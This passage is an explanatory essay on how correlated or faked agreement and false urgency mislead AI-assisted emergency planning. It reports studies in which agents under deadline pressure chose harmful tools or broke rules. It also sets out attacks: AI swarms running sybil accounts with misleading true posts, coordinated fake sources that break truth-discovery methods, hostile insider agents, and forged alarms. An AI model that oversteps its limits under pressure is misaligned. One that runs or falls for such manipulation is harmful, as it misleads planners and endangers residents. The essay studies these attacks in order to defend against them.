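Five independent reports multiply the odds that the road is closed by 243, to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. If four of the five copy the first, they would have repeated it whether or not the road was closed, so they add no evidence. The odds rise only to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. At 96 percent the cell would stop using the road, whereas at 25 percent it would probably send someone to look.

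Many sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. A common way to allow for this is to work out how many independent sources the reports are worth:

> effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Five reports with r = 0.9 are worth 5 / 4.6, or about 1.1 independent sources. Forty such reports are also worth about 1.1, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

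Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that this formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve and are all equally correlated. For yes-or-no reports, it is only a guide. In the simplest version of Bara's model, r is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the common source. Suppose a river gauge is typically off by 10 centimetres, and each person who reads it from a photograph adds a separate error of about the same size, so that r is 0.5. One reader will typically be off by 14 centimetres, and the average of five readers by 11. Adding more readers cannot bring the error below 10, because they all share the gauge's error. Five separate gauges with one reader each would reduce it to about 6.

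A second reading of the same source can therefore help, but further readings soon stop adding anything. Software also can't determine from the reports' text alone whether they share a source. Bara proves this with two matching reports on an even-odds question, each from a source that is right 70 percent of the time. If one report copies the other, they justify 70 percent confidence. If they are independent, they justify about 84.5 percent. A program given only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, so its confidence will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

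### Programs that count reports

Bara first tested the mathematics in a simulation without any language model. A program combined reports estimating an unknown number into a range that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time. With one report, the range contained the true value in 94.9 percent of runs. With 32 reports from one source, a program that treated them as independent produced a much narrower range, which contained the true value in only 38.1 percent of runs. For a program that accounted for the shared source, the figure stayed close to 95 percent. Bara built the shared error into the simulation, so these results confirm the formula but are not evidence of how AI systems behave.

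The language model tests used a small Haiku-class model. It read short memos about fictional companies and worked out each company's total revenue from three figures. A separate formula then combined the model's reports into a range. Across 300 companies, the range contained the true figure 94.0 percent of the time with one report, but only 26.3 percent with 32 reports on the same memo. Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. The range contained the true figure 40.0 percent of the time when all 16 reports came from one memo and 92.7 percent when each came from a different memo. The shared source caused the overconfidence, since 16 reports on separate memos did not produce it.

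The model also tended to repeat its own mistakes. When it reread the same memo, its errors had a correlation of about 0.72. Including the memo's own error raises the correlation between reports to about 0.81, which makes the 32 reports worth roughly 1.2 independent ones. If the model's mistakes had been independent on each reading, the reports would have been worth nearly three. Asking an assistant the same question five times may therefore produce identical answers that are reassuring but not much more reliable than one.

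These tests used one small model and one kind of document. Because a formula combined the posts, the tests also don't show whether a language model reading forty posts would itself treat them as forty independent sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) concludes that duplicated news stories do fool language models acting as judges. The earlier finding that planted passages work when they outnumber genuine ones is consistent with that conclusion.

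### A consensus built from true posts

The copies in these examples all repeat a claim, but an attacker can also create agreement on a claim that no post makes. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with true statements. One AI agent picks true fragments that suit a chosen rumour, a second arranges them into a sequence of posts, and a third checks them against the records and asks for revisions. Sybil accounts then publish the posts. The system is a small AI swarm, a group of AI agents that one actor uses to run many accounts.

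In one example, true posts placed a police officer at the start of the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. An AI agent that read them concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. An attacker could similarly lead the flood cell to conclude that an open bridge is closed, using true posts about a police car beside it, last week's inspection and a coach turning round.

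Hu, He and colleagues tested 14 language models on 1,090 rumours from six news events. Twelve accepted more than 65 percent of the rumours. Acceptance depended heavily on how the posts were arranged. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, it was 77.0 percent with the full system and 26.8 percent with a single agent working from one prompt.

The researchers then tried two common safeguards. In the first, five AI analysts read the feed separately and voted on whether the rumour was true. A majority still accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 percent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. In the second, an AI judge reviewed the original feed and the five analysts' reports, and accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 percent.

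Voting was unlikely to help here. The analysts wrote their first reports without seeing each other's work or knowing which rumour was the target, but they all read the same feed, so the same misleading arrangement of posts could affect them all. Voting also improves a decision only if each voter is right more than half the time. If five analysts each accepted a rumour 70 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would accept it 84 percent of the time. Unlike a vote, the judge could draw on the original posts, but it also received five confident explanations of what they meant.

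The figures measure how often models accepted claims that the posts did not establish. Some of those claims may have been true, so accepting them was not always a factual error. It was still a failure to recognise missing evidence, which matters because planners have to act before anyone knows which rumours are true.

### Conformity among AI agents

Some systems go beyond voting and let AI agents see each other's answers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes two ways this can produce false agreement. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In conformity bias, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. The analysts in the rumour study couldn't conform because they never saw each other's reports,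 so an open discussion might have done even worse.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured conformity in 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered questions with one correct answer, covering knowledge, logic and the comparison of line lengths. Each model saw seven other participants agree on the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to that answer in 13.3 percent of trials. One small Llama model raised the average by conforming in 40.8 percent of trials, while none of the other 11 exceeded 16.9 percent.

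The conformity rate rose to 16.7 percent when the researchers told the model that the others belonged to its own group, and fell to 7.6 percent when they said the others belonged to a different group. Even when the labels were meaningless, a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2 percent of the time. People show the same pattern more strongly. In the 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues adapted, conformity was 32 percent without groups, 58 percent with the person's own group and 8 percent with the other group.

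A correct dissenter, however, affected models and people differently. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, one dissenter cut conformity among people from about 32 to 5.5 percent. Among the models, a dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter did not, conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.4 percent. Labeling a planning system's agents by supplier could therefore weaken a correct warning from one of them.

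Asking the models to reason step by step halved the basic rate to 6.7 percent and removed most of the group effects. This safeguard is easy to add, but it reduced the effect of social pressure on questions the models could often solve alone. In the rumour study, the same instruction made two small models accept more rumours, perhaps because they had more room to explain the false connection.

Conformity also depends on which agents can see each other's answers. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave groups of seven agents 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, all old models by late 2026. In a star-shaped network, one central agent collected the other six answers and decided for the group. In ring-shaped networks, each agent saw the answers of a few neighbours, and in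 a complete network, every agent saw all the answers. A setting called α controlled how much weight an agent gave its own answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (full independence).

The central agent was right on 66 to 69 percent of claims when it ignored its own view, and on 75 to 78 percent when it ignored everyone else's. Its accuracy was highest, at 80 to 82 percent, when α was 0.75. Han and colleagues call this setting self-reliant, but the other agents still have a lot of influence. If all the agents are equally confident, the central agent's answer counts as three votes and each of the other six agents' answers counts as one. The central agent would therefore keep its answer if four of the six disagreed with it, but change it if five did.

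The GPT-4o groups agreed sooner in denser networks. With α at 0.75, they took 5.1 rounds on average when each agent had two neighbours and 3.4 when each had six. Han and colleagues warn that dense connections also make a group more likely to settle confidently on a wrong answer. But average accuracy rose from 79 to 85 percent between those two networks, although differences of a few points may be chance. Fast agreement was therefore not in itself a sign of error, but it gives an observer less time to see any agent hesitate.

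### One hostile agent

A hostile agent inside the group can argue directly with the others. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, using groups of three honest GPT-4o agents and one attacker. The agents started at random points on a line numbered from 0 to 20, and the honest ones had ten rounds to gather at the same point. Without an attacker, they succeeded in 95 percent of games. An attacker given only a hidden instruction to prevent agreement cut this to 86 percent, and one trained for the task cut it to 83 percent.

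The effect was modest and uneven. When all three honest agents were told to be suggestible, the untrained attacker reduced success from 96 to 72 percent. In a group of two stubborn agents and one neutral one, success rose from 82 to 92 percent with the untrained attacker, and to 96 percent with the trained one. Sun and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination, so some of these differences are probably noise.

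The experiment measured whether one agent could prevent a group from agreeing. It doesn't show that one agent can lead a group to a false answer of its choice, which is the greater danger for a planning staff. Soffer and colleagues' models did follow wrong answers, but under pressure from seven participants. Preventing agreement could still harm the flood cell if its assistant waited for several agents to agree before ranking the roads, because the river would keep rising in the meantime.

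### Why weighing sources can fail

Long before language models, computer scientists developed "truth discovery" methods for settling conflicts between sources. These methods estimate together which claims are true and which sources are reliable. A typical method starts by weighting all sources equally and accepting the best-supported claims. It then gives more weight to the sources that made those claims, recounts the support, and repeats until the results stop changing. This works well when honest sources tend to agree on the truth and make different mistakes.

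An actor who controls many sources can make them all report the same falsehood. Suppose four residents report that the bridge is open and ten fake accounts report that it is closed. A system that weights sources by whether they match the majority will accept the closure, then give the fake accounts more weight and the residents less. The next count will favour the closure even more. The residents' reports may also get less weight on other questions, such as whether the school is open.

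Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, measured this failure in four well-known methods. One dataset lists book authors according to 895 bookstores, which often disagree. The researchers added fake sources that all gave the same wrong author, then checked 100 books whose authors they knew.

| Fake sources per book | TruthFinder | ACCU | CATD | CRH |
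|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 55% | 58% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 55% | 59% |
| 5 | 12% | 29% | 42% | 59% |
| 10 | 1% | 6% | 10% | 23% |

The figures are the share of books for which each method still found the right author. Accuracy collapsed once there were about as many fake sources as honest ones. For a typical book, only four honest stores wrote the correct author's name the same way. When each fake source gave a different wrong author, accuracy did not fall, which shows that coordination among the fakes caused the collapse.

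A second dataset contained about 20 human judgements on each of 1,000 items. With up to five fakes per item, CRH, CATD and ACCU beat a majority vote by 4 to 26 percentage points. CATD and ACCU fell to zero at ten fakes, and CRH at 20. The methods therefore help against a small attack but can fail suddenly when the attacker adds a few more accounts.

Planners often ask questions that few honest reports address. If only three residents have seen the bridge tonight, an attacker may need just three or four fake accounts. The study is a preprint by independent researchers, who did not test versions of these methods that look for copying between sources. Such versions might resist fake accounts better, especially if the attacker doesn't try to hide the copying.

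### Posts, ratings, forecasts and markets

Planners also see apparent agreement among people, which is easiest to fake in public posts. An operator who wrote forty posts by hand would tend to repeat phrases, but an AI swarm can give each account its own style, spelling mistakes and reason for being near the bridge. It can also run the accounts for months beforehand, posting about football and bin collections, so that by the night of the flood they have the long, ordinary histories that moderators look for in real users.

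Ratings lack even the small clues that posts contain. In the earlier shelter example, an assistant that received only the average could not see that the fake ratings had all arrived in one afternoon. It would need the number of ratings, their dates and some history of the accounts.

Crowd forecasts combine many people's estimates of how likely an event is, and the method of combining them affects how easily someone can manipulate the result. Suppose 20 honest forecasters each put the chance of a levee failure at 10 percent, and an attacker adds five accounts that say 95 percent. The average rises to 27 percent, while the median, or middle estimate, stays at 10. The attacker would need more than 20 accounts to raise the median to 95 percent. However, the median would also stay at 10 if the five high estimates came from engineers who had just seen a crack in the levee. Giving more weight to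 forecasters with good records would increase the engineers' influence if they had such records, but an attacker could build good records by answering easy questions first.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays £1 if a ceasefire collapses this week, a price of 10p suggests that traders think the chance is about 10 percent. An attacker who wants planners to expect a collapse can buy contracts until the price reaches 40p. But if the chance is still 10 percent, traders who sell at 40p make an average profit of 30p per contract, and their selling pushes the price back down. Opening ten more accounts wouldn't help the attacker, because a trade's effect on the price depends on the amount of money behind it.

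That correction depends on other traders having good information, enough money and time to act. A busy market on a major election is more likely to meet these conditions than a quiet one on a local ceasefire. The attacker may also be willing to lose money. Buying 1,000 contracts at an average of 25p would cost £250, and their expected value would be about £100, so the attacker would expect to lose about £150. That would be trivial for a government that wanted to mislead a rival's military staff. Even if traders corrected the price within an hour, an assistant could change its forecast before they did. Averaging the price over a day would weaken the attack, but would also delay the response to real news.

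Different signals can also influence each other. A journalist writes about the jump in the price, forecasters read the article and raise their estimates, and the assistant then retrieves the article, the forecasts and the price. All three could come from one purchase, even though they look like different kinds of evidence.

### What the remedies catch and what they throw away

Counting original sources addresses the problem most directly. In Bara's tests with one memo, when a program had information on which reports came from the memo, its ranges contained the true figure between 85 and 94 percent of the time, even with 32 reports. Adding a correction for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes brought this to between 94 and 95 percent, but Bara decided to test the correction only after seeing the simpler program fall short.

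The flood cell could do a rough version of this by hand. Beside "bridge closed", the display would show "40 posts, 1 original photograph" instead of "40 reports". This requires provenance records, which an attacker has a strong incentive to falsify. Even accurate records can mislead, because two road sensors from different suppliers may share a power line and fail together.

Strict counting can also discard information. If two engineers read the same inspection report, and one mentions the weight limit while the other mentions a cracked pier, they have one source but two relevant facts. A rule that counted their statements as one and kept only the first would omit the cracked pier.

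Down-weighting near-copies needs no such records, because software can compare the wording of reports and group similar ones together. This should catch an attacker who pastes one post forty times. Bara tested how well it works when similar wording doesn't indicate a shared origin, by having a program rewrite the explanations in reports without changing their estimates. At a balanced grouping threshold, the software wrongly merged 62 percent of report pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording. It wrongly separated 85 percent of pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. No threshold kept both error rates low.

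The test was deliberately hard, so results would probably be better on ordinary documents. But an AI swarm can easily vary its wording, while honest officials often use the same standard phrases. If the police, the road authority and a bus driver all report "Bridge road closed", the software might treat three independent observations as one.

Agreement between AI models can be informative even when the models are similar. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked whether academic references produced by language models were real. Of all the references given by any model, 16.5 percent matched a real work. That share rose to 87.4 percent for references that at least two models gave for the same request, and to 91.8 percent for those from at least three. When a single model gave the same reference in at least two of three attempts, the reference matched a real work 88.9 percent of the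 time, compared with 28.6 percent for references that appeared only once.

This is compatible with Bara's result because the two kinds of error behave differently. Invented references vary from one attempt to the next, so two models seldom invent the same one, whereas Bara's model tended to make the same mistake about the same memo. Agreement is therefore a useful check against random invention but a poor one against a shared mistake. If an attacker planted a false reference where several models would find it, their agreement would be weak evidence that the reference was real.

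Before relying on agreement between models, a supplier could estimate r for the formula by measuring how often the models make the same mistake on questions with known answers. The estimate would cover only ordinary errors, since an attack may affect every model at once.

Giving more weight to sources with a proven record limits what new fake accounts can do. Maguluri and colleagues built a database that ranks established sources above unknown ones, however many unknown ones agree. It found the right author for 63 percent of the books and the right label for 92.7 percent of the items, regardless of the number of fakes. With few fakes, CRH did slightly better on the labels, at about 95 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking fails if an attacker first builds up a good record. It also discounts honest newcomers, as a rating system does when it gives new accounts less weight.

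Keeping agents' first judgements separate prevents conformity, because an agent can't follow answers it hasn't seen. This is easy to do, since the agents can work at the same time and the system only has to store their answers before discussion starts. But separation doesn't help if they all read the same misleading feed, as the rumour study showed. The flood assistant could instead give one agent the gauges, another the police messages and a third the public posts. Agreement between them would then be stronger evidence, because an attacker would have to corrupt several channels. However, each agent would have less information, and the one that saw only gauges couldn't identify a blocked drain as the cause of an odd reading.

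Keeping agents permanently separate can also make their answers worse. In Han and colleagues' star network, the central agent did worse when it ignored the others completely than when it gave them some weight. A sensible compromise is to record the agents' first answers, let them compare evidence, and show the duty officer their answers from before and after the comparison. If four agents changed their answers after reading one message, the officer could then examine that message.

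A more direct remedy is to check what the evidence establishes, however many agents accept it. Hu, He and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would prove the claim. It flagged 91.1 percent of the misleading feeds, compared with 4.4 percent of ordinary feeds about the same events. Telling AI agents the result improved the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

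The monitor does not combine posts, so it can reject a sound conclusion that rests on several of them. For example, one resident might report that the lane is the only way to the hill road, and another that a tree has blocked the lane. The conclusion that nobody can reach the hill road requires both posts. For claims that were not rumours, presented in the same style as the misleading feeds, the monitor found a directly supporting post in only 38.8 percent of cases.

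Recording dissent preserves information that is lost when only the result of a vote is reported. Only three of the five analysts voted to accept a rumour about the number of hostages in the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, but the final decision was the same as if all five had agreed. The duty officer would be able to see that the question was still open if the display showed "3 of 5".

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, designed a fact-checking system that looks for disagreement by searching Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for evidence on a claim and on its opposite. It then shows the model's confidence with each source. This makes opposing evidence more likely to appear, but combining the sources had mixed results. On one set of disputed political and social claims, the largest model's accuracy rose from 44 percent with Google alone to 57 percent with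 all three sources. On another set of political claims, it fell from 42 to 32 percent, probably because Wikipedia and PubMed contained little useful evidence and diluted the evidence from Google.

The system's method of removing duplicates could also lose good evidence. As Biswas and Uzuner define it, the method drops any sentence that turns up in both searches, instead of keeping one copy. It might drop a sentence such as "the bridge reopened at noon" because the sentence is relevant both to the claim that the bridge is closed and to the claim that it is open.

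Showing dissent to a person is safer than showing it to other agents, because a correct dissenter sometimes made the models in Soffer and colleagues' study more likely to follow the wrong majority. But an attacker can fake dissent as easily as agreement. A few accounts claiming that the valley road has flooded could make a well-supported route look disputed. The duty officer would do better to ask what each side has seen than to count how many are on it, since one road camera could provide better evidence than all of those accounts.

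## Does false urgency defeat checking?

Phoning the school's caretaker before the coaches leave takes a few minutes and could expose a false story about the school. An attacker who has planted such a story gains a lot if the duty officer believes there is no time to call. A false urgency cue can create that belief directly, so people spend less time on checks. It can also work through the AI system, which may rank an alarming item first and push more reliable ones out of sight.

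False urgency can influence an AI system without a hidden command, because many systems are built to sort items by urgency. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) describes a test in which a language model compares two patients' messages and decides from the text alone which is more urgent. That patient sees a doctor first. The test didn't include dishonest messages, but a sender could presumably move up such a queue by exaggerating.

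False urgency can take several forms. A forged deadline puts a false time limit on a real event, for example through a fake message from the coach company saying that its drivers must stop work at ten. A forged alarm warns of an invented event, such as a levee failing within forty minutes. A flood of alerts overwhelms the staff, though each one may be minor or even true. An AI summary can also overstate urgency without any tampering, for instance by turning an inspector's note about slight seepage into "levee at risk of failure".

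*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that in less urgent cases, the chatbots' errors were mostly recommendations for more urgent care than needed. Adjusting each chatbot's ratings improved accuracy without causing more missed emergencies, which suggests that much of the problem was where the chatbots set the thresholds for urgency. Such caution may suit a single patient, but if the flood assistant marked most items urgent, the duty officer would learn very little from the label.

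### When a check is worth the delay

Suppose an alarm arrives and the duty officer can either act at once or check first. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the alarm is true.
- F is the cost of acting on a false alarm.
- c is the share of false alarms that the check exposes.
- D is the cost of the delay if the alarm is true.

Acting at once costs F whenever the alarm is false, or (1 − p)·F on average. Checking first costs D whenever the alarm is true, and still costs F when the check misses a false one. That averages p·D + (1 − p)·(1 − c)·F. If the check never rejects a true alarm, checking first is cheaper when

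> (1 − p)·F·c > p·D

With p = 0.3, F = 100, c = 0.8 and D = 40, the left side is 56 and the right side is 12, so the officer should check. F and D can be in any unit, such as the number of people put in serious danger, as long as both use the same one.

An attacker can defeat the check by making it look like a bad bargain. In this example, a forged deadline succeeds if it makes D seem larger than about 187, nearly five times its true value. Other cues distort other quantities:

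| Cue | What it distorts | When checking stops looking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Forged deadline | Cost of delay, D | D seems to exceed 187 |
| Forged alarm | Chance that the alarm is true, p | p seems to exceed 0.67 |
| Flood of alerts | Share of false alarms exposed, c | c falls below 0.17 |
| Overstated AI summary | p and D together | For example, p seems to be 0.5 and D more than 80 |

The last row shows why combined cues are dangerous. Raising p to 0.5 and doubling D to 80 together bring the officer to the break-even point, though neither change would do so alone. A forged levee warning is therefore more effective alongside a few fake posts by residents who claim to have seen the water, because the posts raise p while the warning raises D.

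A flood of alerts works differently because it makes checking less effective. If 200 alerts arrive in ten minutes and each of the cell's five members can check one a minute, they will check only 50. A false alarm then has a one-in-four chance of being checked, so c falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The left side of the rule drops to 14, which makes checking barely worth the delay.

The assumption that a check never rejects a true alarm also matters. A quick but unreliable check can be worse than none when the danger is great enough. Suppose the check wrongly dismisses 15 percent of true alarms, and each such mistake adds a further loss of 1,000. The right side then rises by 45 to 57, and the officer would do slightly better to act at once.

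### Time pressure and reliance on AI advice

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) came close to testing a forged deadline in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked people online to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logic rules. An AI assistant recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a valid but weaker one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

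In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw a countdown for the whole session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. They could ignore the second countdown, and people without timers also had 20 minutes, so the timers changed how urgent the work looked more than how much time people had.

When the AI's advice appeared first, people without timers followed wrong or second-best advice 41 percent of the time, and people with timers followed it 59 percent of the time. The timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds. Accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, while the accuracy of people with no AI help fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Relying on the AI was a reasonable way to save time when its mistakes came at random. But an attacker chooses when the advice is wrong, so the rise from 41 to 59 percent is the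 more relevant result for planners.

The other experiment, with 159 people, found a smaller rise, from 51 to 56 percent, which may be due to chance. Everyone alternated between blocks with and without a timer, and people who had worked with the timer kept working fast after it was removed. If planning staff behave the same way, an early false alarm could weaken their checks for the rest of the night, even after they know it was false.

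Experts also relied more on AI when they had less time, but the effect was small. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). The countdown raised the average from 0.48 to 0.54. At those averages, an expert whose own estimate was 20 points from the AI's would move about 10 points towards it without the countdown and about 11 with it.

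Wrong AI advice overturned correct judgments equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases in each condition. In those cases, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This difference may be chance, because the cases were few and the errors varied widely, but it could also mean that haste makes mistakes larger rather than more frequent.

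*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which appears to report on the same experiment, found an unexpected benefit of time pressure. Without a countdown, the experts gave more weight to AI advice that matched their own mistaken first estimates. The countdown weakened this tendency, although it increased reliance on the AI overall. Time pressure may therefore make people less likely to use the AI to confirm their own errors, but leave them more exposed to the AI's errors.

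High stakes and short deadlines also have different effects. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people worse at telling when to follow AI advice. People who stood to lose money spent 40 percent longer on their first decision and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but they didn't use the advice better overall. An alarm that stresses the danger without setting a deadline might therefore lead the flood cell to spend longer checking, but not necessarily to check better.

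Swaroop and colleagues cite other findings that conflict. In work by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time helped people move away from an AI's answer, but in work by Cao and colleagues, less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance on AI. People in Cao's experiments made their own decision before they saw the advice, so those in a hurry may have kept their first answer. The effect of haste may depend on whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own.

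Research on false information agrees with most of the AI experiments. A review by Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, reports that people recognise false headlines better when they deliberate and worse when they rely on emotion. It also cites evidence that people tend to believe what they read whether or not they are mentally busy, so removing time pressure would not solve the problem. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) reports a survey of 37 encounters with job scams, in which payments were concentrated in the encounters with urgency cues. None of this work involved AI advice, and the scam sample is too small to show how strong the effect is.

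### Urgent wording and language models

If the urgency cue reaches the AI first, its effect depends partly on the model's task. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) added urgent wording to ordinary test questions. Nearly all the models gave shorter answers, but their accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets of questions. A planner might mainly lose the explanation, since a shorter answer may leave out the caveat that would have prompted a check.

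Urgency seems to do more harm when a model has a forbidden shortcut available. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The safe tool kept returning errors. The researchers then added one of six kinds of pressure, including time limits and scarce resources. All six made models more likely to choose the harmful tool, despite an explicit warning about its consequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest under pressure, at 79 percent on the benchmark's measure of this tendency. These models are now old, but an assistant could face a similar situation if it must confirm an alarm through an official service that is down while a deadline approaches.

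In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) set up similar conflicts, such as a ban on flights combined with a deadline that only a flight could meet. They report that agents broke the rules to complete the task, and that better reasoning made this worse because the models produced more elaborate justifications. A stronger model may therefore be no safer under such pressure.

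In a small test reported in *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026), urgent wording alone had much less effect than explicit permission to take a shortcut. A very small model tried to solve impossible programming tasks and then received one of several follow-up messages. None of its 20 answers to a calm message contained words associated with a shortcut, compared with 3 of 20 after a message saying that the system was down and every minute was hurting users, and 11 after one that explicitly allowed a narrow shortcut. The difference between none and three could easily be chance, and counting words is a crude measure of behaviour.

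Alarms also tend to describe losses, such as the people who will drown, rather than gains, such as the people an evacuation will save. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested this wording in high-stakes decisions, without adding urgency. Rewording gains as losses, with the same probabilities, shifted the advice of all seven models. The recommendation moved to a different category in 36.8 percent of matched comparisons, and in 34.2 percent when the researchers used more conversational prompts.

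*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary study by Ge and colleagues, who found reasoning models largely insensitive to the same change in framing. In its own experiment, letting models read more information did not remove the framing effect in most of them. So a flood assistant with more feeds would not necessarily be less sensitive to how a warning describes the danger.

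The order of information may also matter. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points during a conversation between a nurse and an emergency patient. The models' urgency ratings were no more accurate at the end than after the patient's opening complaint. The complaints were genuine, but the result suggests that an early false alarm could still influence a model after less alarming readings arrive.

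Newer models show some sign of resisting persuasion better. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, found across 126,000 conversations that classic persuasion techniques still worked on three newer models. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that the effects were markedly weaker than in their earlier study. But a model could get better at refusing harmful requests without getting better at judging whether a levee warning is real.

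### Three false alarms

The best-known cases of people checking an alarm with very little time come from nuclear warning systems. None of the following cases was an attack on AI.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Staff checked data from the warning satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live system.

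On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had no timely confirmation from ground radar. He reported a malfunction anyway, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later described his decision as at best a 50-50 guess.

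Petrov had reason to doubt the alarm because it showed too few missiles for a plausible attack. A forger would probably avoid that mistake and could show hundreds, as the test data did in 1979. Staff that year could not rely on the alarm looking implausible, and it was the separate sensors that revealed it was false.

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a missile warning that ended with "This is not a drill." A supervisor had started an unannounced exercise at a change of shift, and its recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". The employee later said he had believed the threat was real. The software asked him to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, but no second person had to approve it.

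About three minutes after the alert, state officials confirmed with the US military's Pacific Command that there was no missile. The correction didn't reach phones until 38 minutes after the alert, partly because the agency had not prepared a message for a false alarm. State planners had expected residents to have about 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and an impact. A three-minute call before sending the alert would have taken at most a quarter of that time and prevented the panic.

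These cases, like the late check on the Chinese ship, show that urgency doesn't always defeat checking, but they can't show how often it does. False alarms that people caught are easier to recognise afterwards than bad decisions that a false alarm helped cause, and no adversary in these cases was adapting the alarm to get past the staff.

### When delay kills

A rule that always favours checking would be dangerous. Suppose 3,600 people live in the flood cell's valley, so the three-hour evacuation moves about 20 of them a minute. If the levee really will fail in forty minutes, a five-minute check leaves behind about 100 people who could have got out. Even if the warning has only a 30 percent chance of being true, the check leaves behind an average of 30 people.

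Whether the check is still worthwhile depends on what the cell would do without it. If the warning only made the cell send people along the valley road to the school three hours early, a false alarm would do little harm, and the duty officer should give the order at once. But if the warning led the cell to send everyone to the low-lying sports hall, a false alarm could endanger all 3,600 people. The cell can therefore save time by checking only the part of a recommendation that departs from the sound plan.

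In some settings, the short deadline is real and no staff procedure can extend it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that missile flight times are shorter between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, which increases the pressure to retaliate quickly. It also warns that military AI may shorten decision times further and that recommendations with no visible reasoning can bias commanders towards acting. D is already high in such settings, but F could be a nuclear war. The harm from delay doesn't justify skipping the check if acting on a false alarm would do even more harm.

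### Protecting time for a check

The flood cell can make part of the decision under less pressure by agreeing checking times in advance. It could allow five minutes to check a levee warning and fifteen to check a shelter closure, whatever deadline the message gives. It could also display how long remains before the valley road floods, according to its own gauges. An attacker who knows the rule can exploit its exception for emergencies that leave no time to check by forging a warning that the levee is failing now. The cell therefore also has to agree which safe step it will take when it can't check.

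Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's is one of the few measures that researchers have tested under time pressure. When Swaroop and colleagues did this, people with timers followed bad advice in 44 percent of cases instead of 59 percent. They took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, which would be a short delay for a decision about a shelter. The benefit would shrink if the same false alarm had already reached the duty officer's phone, because it could then shape both the officer's answer and the AI's.

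Confirmation through a second channel helped in 1979 and would have helped in Hawaii. The caller has to use a number from the flood plan, not one from the message, or the attacker may answer. The channel also has to be open when the cell needs it. Someone who sends a forged levee warning can jam the inspector's phone line with calls, so an unanswered call doesn't confirm the warning, and the cell needs another contact.

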